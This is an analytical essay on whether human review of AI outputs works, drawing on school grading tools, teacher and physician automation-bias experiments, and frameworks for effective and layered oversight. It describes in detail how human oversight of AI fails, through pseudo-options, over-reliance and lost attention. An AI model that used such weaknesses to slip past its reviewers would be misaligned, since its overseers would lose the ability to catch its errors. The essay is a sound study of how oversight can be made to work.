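### A school district buys a grading tool

In summer 2023, San Diego's school district bought a tool that suggests grades for writing assignments. According to The Markup's *California’s Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI deals* (2024), the tool was part of a broader contract with the publisher Houghton Mifflin. The school board approved the contract unanimously and without discussion, along with more than 70 other items. Nobody on the board seems to have known about the tool. Voice of San Diego (2024) found in board documents that the contract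 cost about $83,000 and included dozens of training sessions. Jen Roberts, a teacher who used the tool, said it saved her time and reduced burnout but sometimes gave students the wrong grade.

The tool only suggested grades, which a teacher could correct, so San Diego could truthfully have said that it kept a human in the loop.

A district that followed Green's procedure would first check whether the use crossed a red line. The policy in New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* bars staff from using AI for grading in 2026–27, or for decisions about placement, promotion or graduation, so a district with that policy would not buy the tool. A district without such a rule would then ask which kinds of work need discretion, and might consider the tool for short science answers but not for personal essays.

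The district would then test the tool on work from its own students. Suppose experienced teachers agree on the right marks for 200 papers, and the tool gets 20 of them wrong. That measures the tool's accuracy but not whether teachers can oversee it, so the district asks a group of its teachers to review the tool's marks. They correct 8 of the 20 wrong marks but change 9 of the 180 right ones to wrong ones, which leaves 21 wrong. Other teachers, who mark the same papers without the tool, get 18 wrong.

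On these figures, review makes the tool's marks slightly less accurate, and students would get more accurate marks if the district did not buy the tool. The district could redesign the screen and run the trial again, keep the tool for practice exercises, or drop the tool. It should look at the size of the errors as well as their number. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* points out that average gains can hide rare but serious failures.

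If the results were good, the district would publish them, along with a plan to log overrides and have teachers re-mark a sample of papers blind each term. The board would discuss the report in public and vote on it as a separate item.

Such a trial is hard to run well, because teachers who know that someone has planted errors will probably look harder than usual. Gaube and colleagues warn more generally that it is difficult to turn legal requirements for oversight into testable criteria. A quicker check, which *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends, is to establish whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently. A district could do this in a week, but a teacher can have all five and still miss errors, so the check can rule out a bad arrangement without proving that the rest are good.

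### How saving time weakens the reviewer

Green's trial takes place before the purchase. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) gives a reason to repeat it later. Nicolas Spatola, a social psychologist, argues that governments confuse "human presence" with "human judgment". Agencies bring in AI to save time, and the same time pressure and productivity targets discourage officials from questioning its output. After months of mostly helpful answers, deferring to the AI becomes a reasonable habit.

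His evidence comes partly from *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (2024), an experiment in which a chatbot gave people instructions, answers, or both. Spatola reports that formats designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the chatbot later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

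Spatola's conclusion about benefits offices is an inference from a chatbot experiment, and a similar inference is plausible for marking. If a teacher needs six minutes to mark a paper and two to review an AI's mark, 150 papers take 5 hours instead of 15. Schools buy the tool to save that time, but the teacher used to spend it reading the work closely. She can't save all ten hours and still read as closely as before. Spatola wants agencies to test whether staff can detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, and to keep monitoring for over-reliance once it is in use. Following that advice, a district that tested its teachers in September would have to test them again in the spring.

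### What the loop metaphor leaves out

Wilson and colleagues also argue that the "loop" metaphor hides how people and machines combine. Designers decide who contributes first and whether the machine acts unless someone stops it. The person and the machine may do the same task or different parts of it, and each may have information the other lacks. "In the loop" describes very little of this, though all of it affects which errors a person can catch.

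Two districts could both advertise a teacher in the loop, and a parent couldn't tell from the advertisements whether the teacher checks the AI's marking. In one district, the AI marks spelling and the teacher marks the argument, so nobody catches the AI's mistakes in marking spelling. In the other, the teacher and the AI both mark everything, so the teacher has a chance to notice those mistakes.

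Wilson and colleagues also describe an incentive to use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, so a company could have gained by claiming to have one in the loop without giving further details. This fits Green's account of how oversight rules help vendors avoid accountability.

The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure whether the phrase misleads anyone. Changing the wording would probably achieve little by itself, because a board that hears "a teacher will check every mark" is no less reassured than one that hears "human in the loop". The paper's practical advice is to ask what effect the person is supposed to have and what evidence shows it, which applies to either wording.

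### Weak review may still be worth having

Green's evidence shows that people are unreliable reviewers, but it doesn't show that their reviews do no good. Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 marks wrong, and teachers correct only 30 of them and make 9 of the 900 right ones wrong. This is poor quality control, but it still reduces the number of wrong marks from 100 to 79.

The studies Green cites don't all count equally against review. Review does net harm when people's overrides make a good algorithm's results worse. But people who merely trust an algorithm too much may still catch some errors, though fewer than policymakers hope. The London officers who believed too many matches, for example, could still have rejected some false ones. The findings about judges are harder to interpret, because a judge who detains someone against a tool's advice may be weighing something the tool ignores. Green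 says that pretrial tools leave out factors that judges must balance. He also acknowledges contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Weak review can give false assurance even when it catches some errors. Suppose the district could have bought a more expensive tool that gets only 50 marks in 1,000 wrong, but chose the cheaper one because teachers would be checking. The teachers reduce the errors to 79 in 1,000, so students still get more wrong marks than they would have got from the better tool with no review.

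The argument that individual review gives false assurance depends on whether the promise of review changes what agencies buy. Green shows that agencies, vendors and courts cite human discretion when they defend their tools, but he doesn't show that they would have refused the tools without it. *Loomis* is the strongest evidence, because the court made judicial discretion a condition of using COMPAS. For schools, the claim is plausible but nobody has demonstrated it. San Diego's board didn't know it was buying the tool, so it can't have relied on a teacher's review.

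### Who in a school district could do this

An elected school board, which seems the natural body for Green's second stage, can judge only what it sees. San Diego's board saw one line among dozens. San Francisco's district signed a contract with OpenAI three weeks before seeking the board's approval, according to San Francisco Public Press' *School district approves OpenAI contract bypassing board and raising student privacy concerns*.

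In New York City, the largest school system in the United States, public bodies have shown that they can stop a purchase. Chalkbeat's *NYC withdraws $1.9 million proposal for AI reading tutor* (2024) reports that the city's comptroller, its financial watchdog, objected to the contract in December 2024, and that officials withdrew it hours before the Panel for Educational Policy was due to vote. In August 2026, the panel failed to approve a $1.65 million Oracle contract for staffing systems, amid what Chalkbeat's *AI backlash hits NYC school IT systems* describes as scepticism about data privacy and AI spending. It approved the contract in October after officials warned of disruption (Zimmerman, 2026, *Oracle deal wins NYC school board approval*). But a board can weigh evidence about how well teachers oversee a tool only if somebody has produced that evidence.

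New York City Public Schools says that it checks products for data privacy and security before buying them. It doesn't yet assess bias or instructional effectiveness, though it says it means to build the capacity to do so. Expert advice can also come from interested parties. According to BetaNYC's *NYC paused AI in its classrooms* (2026), the outside council that advised on the city's earlier AI guidance included Google, OpenAI and other companies hoping for the city's business, while the education department's own data privacy group was not allowed to comment before the guidance was released.

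Smaller districts have fewer staff to spare. Alix Gallagher, an education policy researcher at Stanford, told The Markup that it was "close to impossible for districts and schools to keep up", and thought trusted non-profits or state officials should help determine which tools are trustworthy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) proposes that states set purchasing rules, require impact assessments for high-risk systems and give districts technical help.

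A state could run the expensive trials once and leave each board to decide whether it wants the tool. That seems the most realistic version of Green's proposal, but the trial results may not apply everywhere. Green points out that practitioners' responses to an algorithm depend on local details, so teachers with 60 papers a week may catch errors that teachers with 150 would miss. Different versions of a model can also give different results, which is why Stephen Aguilar of the University of Southern California told The Markup that evaluation has to be continuous.

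### Old evidence and newer AI

Every study that Green cites predates ChatGPT, and most concern systems that give a person a score, a label or a forecast. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the standard models of oversight still assume a classifier whose output a human receives. A grading tool built on a large language model also writes a comment and may explain its mark at length.

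Teachers have one advantage over judges who review risk scores, because they can check the AI's mark against the student's answer. If the AI's comment says that the student never named a control variable, the teacher can look for one. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will be arrested next year. Green's claim that checking a prediction is harder than making one is convincing for forecasts but less so for work that already exists.

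A fluent comment can make a wrong mark more persuasive, and checking each statement in the comment takes time. A more accurate AI may also make the teacher less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review résumés and gave a random subset AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one.

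So the older findings give reason to doubt how well teachers and language models work together, but they don't measure it. Green's remedy depends less on those findings than his diagnosis does, because it puts the burden of proof on the agency. A district that believes its teachers can catch this AI's errors would have to show it with evidence from those teachers using this AI.

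## The case for requiring review only where it can work

A district that ran such a test might find that its teachers catch most of the AI's errors in short science answers but few in essays. Supporters of a middle position would then require review where it reduces harm and rely on something else where it doesn't. Some of them take a bad result as a reason to drop the reviewer, while others take it as a sign that the district designed the reviewer's job badly and could improve it.

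### Review on condition that it helps

In July 2023, the Center for Data Innovation published Diebold's *The Department of Education Shouldn’t Treat Human in the Loop*. Diebold praised several of the Department's recommendations but thought it was a mistake to make a human in the loop the default for every educational use of AI.

Diebold used the Department's own example of a robot vacuum to argue against the Department's position. Its owner decides where it runs and what kind of cleaning it does, and would only get in the way by joining in. In Diebold's view, much remedial and after-school work is similar, because a person has to set the system up but it then does better alone. If an AI tutor needs an adult for every step, a student with no parent or guardian at home to help with homework gets none.

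The tutor is a good example because if every hint needed review, students would often get no hint, and one bad hint does limited harm. But the vacuum's owner still chooses which rooms it cleans, and so is over the loop. Diebold objects to human involvement in each output, not to human control of the system.

The other example is weaker. In 2017, researchers at MIT designed an algorithm to plan bus routes and school start times for Boston's public schools. According to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), white students were the only racial group whose most common start time under the existing schedule was in the popular slot between 8 and 9 a.m., and only 39% of them started then. Under the new plan, about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started in that slot. Diebold blames the plan's failure on public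 hostility to a supposedly opaque algorithm.

The plan's effects on families were probably a bigger problem than its opacity. It changed 84% of start times, and some families with young children faced a move from 9:30 to 7:15. The superintendent wrote in a letter quoted by WGBH (2017) that the changes had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, opposed the plan because poorer households would find it harder to adjust. The district did keep the algorithm's bus routes, which saved it an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year.

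Diebold has a point about fairness. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito describes co-signing an article that criticised the changes and later concluding that the plan was better for most people. Nearly all the protesters in a photograph were white, while white families made up about 15% of the school system. Ito also thinks that some people were upset because an algorithm was making the decisions.

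But no human-in-the-loop rule blocked Boston's plan. Officials chose the algorithm's goals, voted in principle for the result, and then dropped it under public pressure. According to The Regulatory Review, families lacked an explanation of the trade-offs and a way to have an unworkable schedule reconsidered. The case is therefore better evidence about institutional oversight than about review.

In *Human Oversight Done Right*, a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) states the condition more exactly. Before anyone relies on human oversight for a high-risk use, a test should establish whether people can judge the quality of the AI's advice and overrule it when necessary. The simplest test compares the outcomes under oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. If oversight fails to prevent harm, makes it worse or introduces new bias, Walter wants the law to limit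 or prohibit it.

The same teacher could pass this test on one task and fail it on another. If she catches 60% of wrong marks and wrongly changes 2% of correct ones, reviewing 1,000 essay marks with 100 errors would leave 58 errors, but reviewing 1,000 quiz marks with 10 errors would leave about 24. She would probably make fewer mistakes on a quiz with an answer key, so the district would have to measure her rates for each task.

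Walter presents this as an alternative to Green, whom the brief describes as wanting to abandon human oversight altogether. That overstates the gap, since Green also wants tests before deployment and doesn't want algorithms to decide alone. They differ over what to do when review fails the test. Under Green's procedure, a district that can't show that its teachers can oversee an essay grader may have to go back to teachers marking by themselves. Walter would remove the reviewer, but doesn't say whether the AI should then decide alone or be removed as well. That omission hardly matters for a weekly quiz, but it does for an essay that decides a university place, because showing that the teacher is a poor safeguard doesn't show that the AI is safe without one.

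### What a school owes besides accuracy

A test that counts errors can't settle every case, because a school may owe its students more than a correct result. *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas, 2022) compares a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. A patient may care only about how accurate the diagnosis is, not whether a doctor or an AI produces it. With a robot judge, however, something would be lost even if its sentences were less biased and more consistent than a human judge's. It could not answer for the sentence as a person can, and it has no part in the reciprocity between citizens that Tasioulas thinks the rule of law depends on. Tasioulas adds in *Community Perspective* that people support trial by jury even if a panel of experts would reach better verdicts.

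*Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) applies a similar argument to people who already have duties to the person they are deciding about, such as doctors and judges. Susienka argues that someone who receives a life sentence, or whose insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for their particular life. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight". On this view, leaving the decision to an AI fails to respect the person, even if human experts would have decided the same way.

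A teacher has duties of this kind to her students, so the argument plausibly covers a decision to expel a student or accuse one of cheating. It doesn't cover an after-school tutor's hints. Susienka claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases and leaves it to public debate to decide which ones. Green similarly doubts that people should have a general right to human decisions, but holds that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics and context.

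This reply to Diebold and Walter succeeds for a small class of decisions, but even there it doesn't protect students from a teacher's mistakes. A student wrongly failed by a conscientious teacher has had the teacher's full attention but still loses her place on the course, and she might have preferred a correct mark from a machine. The reply also gives little support to the kind of review that busy schools are likely to practise. A teacher who spends thirty seconds before approving an AI's recommendation to expel a student has borne no moral weight. If Susienka is right, a person has to make such a decision, and the AI can at most advise.

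### Four things an overseer needs

Supporters of better-designed oversight think Diebold and Walter give up on the reviewer too early. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) warn against dismissing human oversight before anyone has said what would make it effective. They think its main purpose is to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, so a teacher who has only three of these can still fail.

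An overseer has causal power if she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A teacher lacks it if she reads an essay closely and corrects the AI's score from 5 to 7, but the gradebook syncs with the grading system overnight and restores the 5. Sterz and colleagues call this a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that isn't connected to anything.

Managers can also create pseudo-options. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override the algorithm, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so. Overseers who lose power may also feel they know less. In *Don't blame me* (2026),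 an experiment involving a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and the action that would avert it. Suppose the grader converts handwritten essays into typed text before marking them, and the teacher sees only the typed version. In one essay, the software has dropped a paragraph that the student wrote in the margin. The teacher reads the text carefully, agrees that the argument has a gap, and confirms a low mark. She understands the output but doesn't know that part of the essay is missing. Sterz and colleagues point out that the AI Act's list of what overseers must be able to do includes interpreting a system's output but nothing about its input.

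The third condition, self-control, is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. A teacher reviewing her 140th essay at eleven at night may have the original in front of her, the authority to change the mark and the intention to be fair, and still take in nothing she reads. Sterz and colleagues treat this as a fault in the job if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. EDPS gives the example of the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American investigators blamed her distraction but also found that Uber's system did too little to keep drivers attentive.

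A teacher with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to everyone's interests. If a school demands a written justification for every override but none for a confirmation, a teacher who knows that a 5 is too low, and could easily change it, may let it stand to avoid the form. The school meant the rule to make her accountable, but Sterz and colleagues warn that accountability can backfire in this way. Robodebt, an Australian scheme, sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. Its staff had the power and understanding to stop wrong notices, according to EDPS, but management set targets that rewarded volume, and many staff processed the notices without proper review.

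The conditions are not always easy to tell apart. The Uber driver may have lacked self-control or may not have cared enough about the job. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in "learned carelessness", the habit of paying less attention to a system that has worked well for a long time.

A more serious problem is that the account is close to being true by definition. An attentive, well-meaning teacher with full authority who still misses an error must have lacked epistemic access, because she didn't know that the mark was wrong. So no experiment could show that a teacher met all four conditions and failed, and a district can't use the conditions to predict whether its teachers will succeed. Sterz and colleagues say they intentionally left open how much power and knowledge is enough, because different tasks need different amounts. Inspectors would struggle to measure these amounts.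 *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that conventional compliance tests can't easily check whether overseers properly understand a system's limits or stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it.

The conditions are more useful for finding out why review has failed. It can fail because a teacher's gradebook discards her changes or because she is half asleep, and neither extra marking time nor a better gradebook would fix both problems. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a workshop-based study, adds that designers can make the work more motivating but may not be able to stop someone with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

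One way to help a tired teacher is to give her fewer essays to review. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the AI proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set contains only a 5, the essay gets that mark without review. If it contains 5, 6 and 7, the teacher chooses among them. On certain tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they had to choose from the set. The method requires review only where it is likely to help, and it partly answers the worry that nobody can tell in advance which cases are unusual. But the 95% is an average over all essays, and some of the marks given without review will be wrong without the teacher ever seeing them. A teacher who must choose among 5, 6 and 7 also cannot give an 8 to an essay that deserves one.

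### Three kinds of oversight for an essay grader

The Dagstuhl framework divides oversight among several people, so no single teacher has to meet every condition for every kind of error. Gaube and colleagues divide any arrangement into a task layer, which contains the work the AI does or assists, and an oversight layer, which contains the work of watching it.

For an AI essay grader, the task layer would consist of:

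- the task, which is to mark essays accurately, fairly and on time
- the AI system, which turns scanned handwriting into text and proposes a mark and a comment
- the people, who are the teacher using the marks and the students receiving them
- the organisation, including the school's marking policy and its deadlines

The oversight layer has parallel components: the risks to reduce, the tools for spotting them, the overseers, and their time and reporting lines. Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks for problems across many outputs and changes the system or how people use it. Compliance oversight enforces the law and contracts. The table adapts their example of an AI that scores recorded job interviews.

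| Oversight | Who watches | What they watch for | On what data | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Class teacher | A wrong mark on one essay | The original scan, the typed text, the mark scheme and a warning about hard-to-read handwriting | Change the mark before release, or ignore the AI and mark the essay herself |
| Systemic | District assessment analyst, with the vendor's engineers | Marks that drift over time or run low for one group | All marks and overrides, a sample that teachers have re-marked blind, and results by first language | Warn teachers, switch the grader off, or have the vendor retrain it |
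| Compliance | District compliance officer | Discrimination, or a breach of law or contract | Reports from teachers and the analyst, system logs and the vendor's test results | Suspend the grader and require a fix before it returns |

At each level, overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Suppose a teacher raises the marks of three students who have recently learned English. She suspects a pattern, but three low marks could easily be chance, so she reports them. The analyst compares 2,000 of the AI's marks with blind re-marks and finds that the AI scores such students a mark and a half too low on average and everyone else about right. The compliance officer decides that this is unlawful discrimination and suspends the grader. The teacher could correct the three marks before the students saw them, which the analyst couldn't, but she needed the analyst's larger sample to establish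 the pattern.

The arrangement can fail within a level, and it can also fail because overseers at different levels rely on each other. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for the interview system, they noticed that each of two designated overseers might leave the work to the other. Similarly, a teacher who knows that an analyst is checking the marks might read less carefully. Many schools also have no analyst, so a district or state would have to supply one.

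Gaube and colleagues tried the template on four uses: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This exposed gaps in responsibility, which is useful, but they didn't measure whether it reduced harm. They also leave open what should happen where effective oversight is impossible. Walter proposed limits or a ban in such cases.

### The questions that divide the positions

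Nobody in this debate defends teachers clicking "approve all" without checking, and nearly everyone wants somebody to have the power to stop a harmful system. Those who want every consequential decision reviewed, those who hold the middle position, and Green disagree mainly about six questions.

1. **Do teachers and other experts notice when an AI is wrong?** Reviewing everything makes sense if they usually do under decent conditions, and Green doubts that they do. The middle position needs the answer to vary between tasks in ways that a district can discover beforehand. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks how doctors who are right 80% of the time could spot the errors of an AI that is right 90% of the time. They could if the AI tends to fail on cases that doctors find easy, so the overall percentages don't settle it.
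2. **Are reviewed decisions better?** They might be worse than the AI's decisions alone, which would count against the reviewer, or worse than the professional's alone, which would count against buying the AI. Walter's simplest test makes only the first comparison.
3. **Can a reviewer see bias in individual cases?** If bias shows up only across hundreds of marks, a teacher who reviews every essay can't protect her students from it, and the district needs the analyst more than it needs her review.
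4. **Can training, more time or a better screen make review reliable?** If so, a failed test is a reason to redesign the teacher's job. If not, Sterz and colleagues have described an overseer whom few schools could ever provide, and the district is back to choosing between the AI alone and the teacher alone.
5. **Does good review last?** If it doesn't, a district that has tested its teachers once can't go on relying on the result.
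6. **Does naming a reviewer make anyone answerable?** For Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A school can blame a teacher who lacks them, but she wasn't responsible. Those who want a professional to answer for every serious decision might keep a reviewer who catches few errors, provided that she really can answer for the result.

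## Do teachers and other experts notice AI errors?

The most direct evidence about teachers comes from Greece, where Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*) gave 1,339 working teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark and asked what mark it deserved. They describe their results as the first experimental evidence on whether teachers can spot and correct wrong marks they believe came from an AI.

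### The Greek grading experiment

Each teacher saw one five-part exercise in a subject close to their own, such as mathematics, science or Ancient Greek. They also saw a list of the correct and incorrect parts, and a mark of 5 out of 10 that somebody had supposedly already given.

The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system had given the 5. They also randomly varied the student's work. In the harsh version, four of the five parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2. Teachers could work out the fair mark by counting the correct parts.

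The researchers then measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one, in either direction. A teacher who gave 6 to work worth 8 had a remaining error of 2.

| Fair mark | Supposed source of the 5 | Average remaining error | Share of the original 3-point error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Colleague | 1.38 | 54% |
| 8 | AI | 1.58 | 47% |
| 2 | Colleague | 1.93 | 36% |
| 2 | AI | 1.81 | 40% |

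When the 5 was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought an AI had made it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that teachers left 0.30 points more error under the AI label than under the human label (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), an increase of 22%.

When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no significant difference (an estimated −0.11 points, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.41). The interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so the experiment doesn't show that teachers treat lenient marks from an AI and a colleague alike. But the label's effect differed significantly between the two versions when the researchers analysed them together, which suggests that the direction of the error matters.

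### What the headlines left out

In the harsh version of the experiment, teachers reviewed a mark of 5 when the fair mark was 8, and they removed about half of that error whether the 5 was labelled as a colleague's or an AI's. If every teacher who missed the fair mark went too low, the student received an average of about 6.6 when the 5 seemed to come from a colleague and 6.4 when it seemed to come from an AI. The point and a half that the student loses either way matters more than the extra fifth of a point lost under the AI label. A headline such as EducationHQ's *Teachers more likely to trust AI than humans, even when it's wrong* makes this small effect sound large, and it fits only half of the experiment.

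The average also doesn't show what individual teachers did. Half the error would remain if half the teachers gave an 8 and the other half left the 5 alone, or if every teacher gave a 6.5. The first case would be a catch rate of 50%, while the second would look more like anchoring. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article from Megalokonomou's university, describes the AI label as reducing "the likelihood of correction", but the study's main outcome was the distance from the fair mark, not the share of teachers who corrected the error.

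It is also unclear how much of the remaining error the 5 caused, because no group of teachers marked the work without seeing a mark first. Some teachers might have given the stronger exercise a 7 anyway, perhaps because they thought one part was harder than the others. Goulas and colleagues did find that the effect of the label held when they moved the fair mark up or down by a point. They also report that teachers tended to mark generously in both versions. The news site Silicon Canals points out that generosity pulls a mark towards a fair 8 but away from a fair 2. That may be why more error remained in the lenient version. If so, the teachers who fixed the harsh mark weren't necessarily better at noticing errors.

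Every mark in the experiment was wrong, so it also doesn't measure how often teachers override correct marks. A teacher who added two points to every mark would have done well on the harsh version.

The survey was also very different from ordinary marking. Each teacher judged one exercise, no real student received the mark, and the median teacher finished the whole survey in about seven minutes. The researchers gave 50 cents to charity for each completed survey. Teachers might take more care with a real student's work, but they would also face ambiguous answers, deadlines and fatigue, and the correct parts would not already be ticked. Goulas and colleagues think these conditions could either increase reliance on the AI or prompt more independent judgement.

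### Were confident teachers more easily misled?

For harsh marks, the AI label had a significant effect among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who rated their own technological literacy highly (0.49). The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. Teaching experience made no significant difference.

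Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that the people pushing AI forward in schools "may be the least likely to catch its errors". The evidence for this is weak, though it may be true. Finding a significant effect in one group but not another doesn't show that the groups differ, since the second estimate may be less precise. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about their comparisons because some of the confidence intervals overlap.

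In the public part of their preregistration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) planned to recruit 600 teachers in two groups and compare how closely they followed a human and an AI grader. That part doesn't mention the split between harsh and lenient marks or the subgroups, so it offers limited reassurance about those results, although the researchers may have planned both analyses in the fields that are not public. This evidence is too weak to justify a school choosing its reviewers by age or degree.

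### Why teachers deferred to the harsh AI

After giving their mark, teachers rated the AI or colleague who had supposedly given the 5 on a scale from −5 to +5. They rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, but the difference was smaller when the 5 was harsh. Goulas and colleagues suggest that people read severity as a sign of competence. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap.

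The ratings don't fit this explanation well. The AI label lowered teachers' opinion of the grader's ability, but the explanation requires the label to raise it, and the higher opinion to make teachers leave more of the error in place. In an analysis of this kind, the effect through ability is the change in the ability rating that the label produces, multiplied by the change in the remaining error that goes with a higher rating. The reported effect is positive, so if the first number is negative, the second must be negative too. That would mean that teachers who thought the grader more able corrected more of its error instead of deferring to it.

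Harshness may have made a poorly regarded AI look slightly better. That could help explain why teachers deferred more to a harsh AI than to a lenient one, but not why they deferred more to it than to an equally harsh colleague whom they rated higher. The order of the questions is another difficulty, as Silicon Canals notes, because a teacher who has just let a 5 stand has a reason to speak well of whoever gave it. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive and propose experiments that vary what teachers know about the AI's record, which would be a better test.

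Teachers' views on AI in general are easier to interpret. On average they were slightly unwilling to let it grade (−1.03 on the same scale) and doubted that doing so was ethical (−1.33). *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Megalokonomou as saying that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". A head teacher therefore can't assume that staff who are sceptical of AI will check its marks carefully.

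### Doctors who received wrong advice

An AI's diagnosis is usually harder to check than a list of ticks and crosses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of this task in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six.

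Assessors who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Doctors with unaltered advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice.

Those averages cover all six cases, though only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors in the flawed-advice group still put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with errors. Some must have noticed the error, but others never saw it, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

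The trial compared flawed advice only with good advice, so part of the difference may come from the good advice helping rather than the flawed advice doing harm. An earlier experiment, reported by the trade publication McKnight's Senior Living, included a baseline without AI and showed that wrong advice can make clinicians less accurate than they would be alone. Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3.

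The trial in Pakistan tested 44 doctors on six invented cases, with errors deliberately inserted into half of the AI's advice, so it can't establish how often doctors follow AI mistakes in hospitals. It does show that they can do so even after completing a course on evaluating AI. Better training or screen design might help. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, warnings about the AI's accuracy raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points.

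### Doctors who could have learned that the AI was wrong

Reviewers in schools and hospitals often find out later how a decision turned out, which should help them notice a faulty system. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors learn from such evidence. They recruited people online who said they worked as doctors.

In the first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

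The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients in the "high" group but only 56% of those in the "low" group. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted 50 as correct. Their rating was too optimistic for the "high" group, at 69.5, but accurate for the "low" group, at 51, about whom the AI had been discouraging.

Doctors who followed the classification also made it look right. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "high" patients would recover but only 48% of the "low" ones, because fewer of them received the drug. A doctor who looked only at recovery rates would have thought the AI's prediction was correct. To find the error, she had to compare the treated patients in the two groups. The same thing could happen in a school that puts students with low AI marks in a lower set, teaches them less, and then sees them do worse.

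This can't be the whole explanation, because the second experiment removed the pattern. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so it had no effect. The 118 doctors still gave it to 78% of the "high" group and 37% of the "low" group, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating for both was zero.

The doctors had little reason to doubt the classification at the start, because they knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues accept that following it might have been sensible deference rather than bias, since doctors learn to work within established classifications and protocols. But deference was easier to justify for the first few patients than for the last few, and it doesn't explain why doctors misjudged the drug after seeing 60 results.

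The experiments also had no group that received the classification from a person, so they don't show that doctors defer to an AI more than to any other authority. The team's earlier work suggests that attributing the classification to an AI may not matter much. In *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, members of the public made the same errors with a similar classification that the researchers had not attributed to an AI.

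### Doctors who gave an AI too little weight

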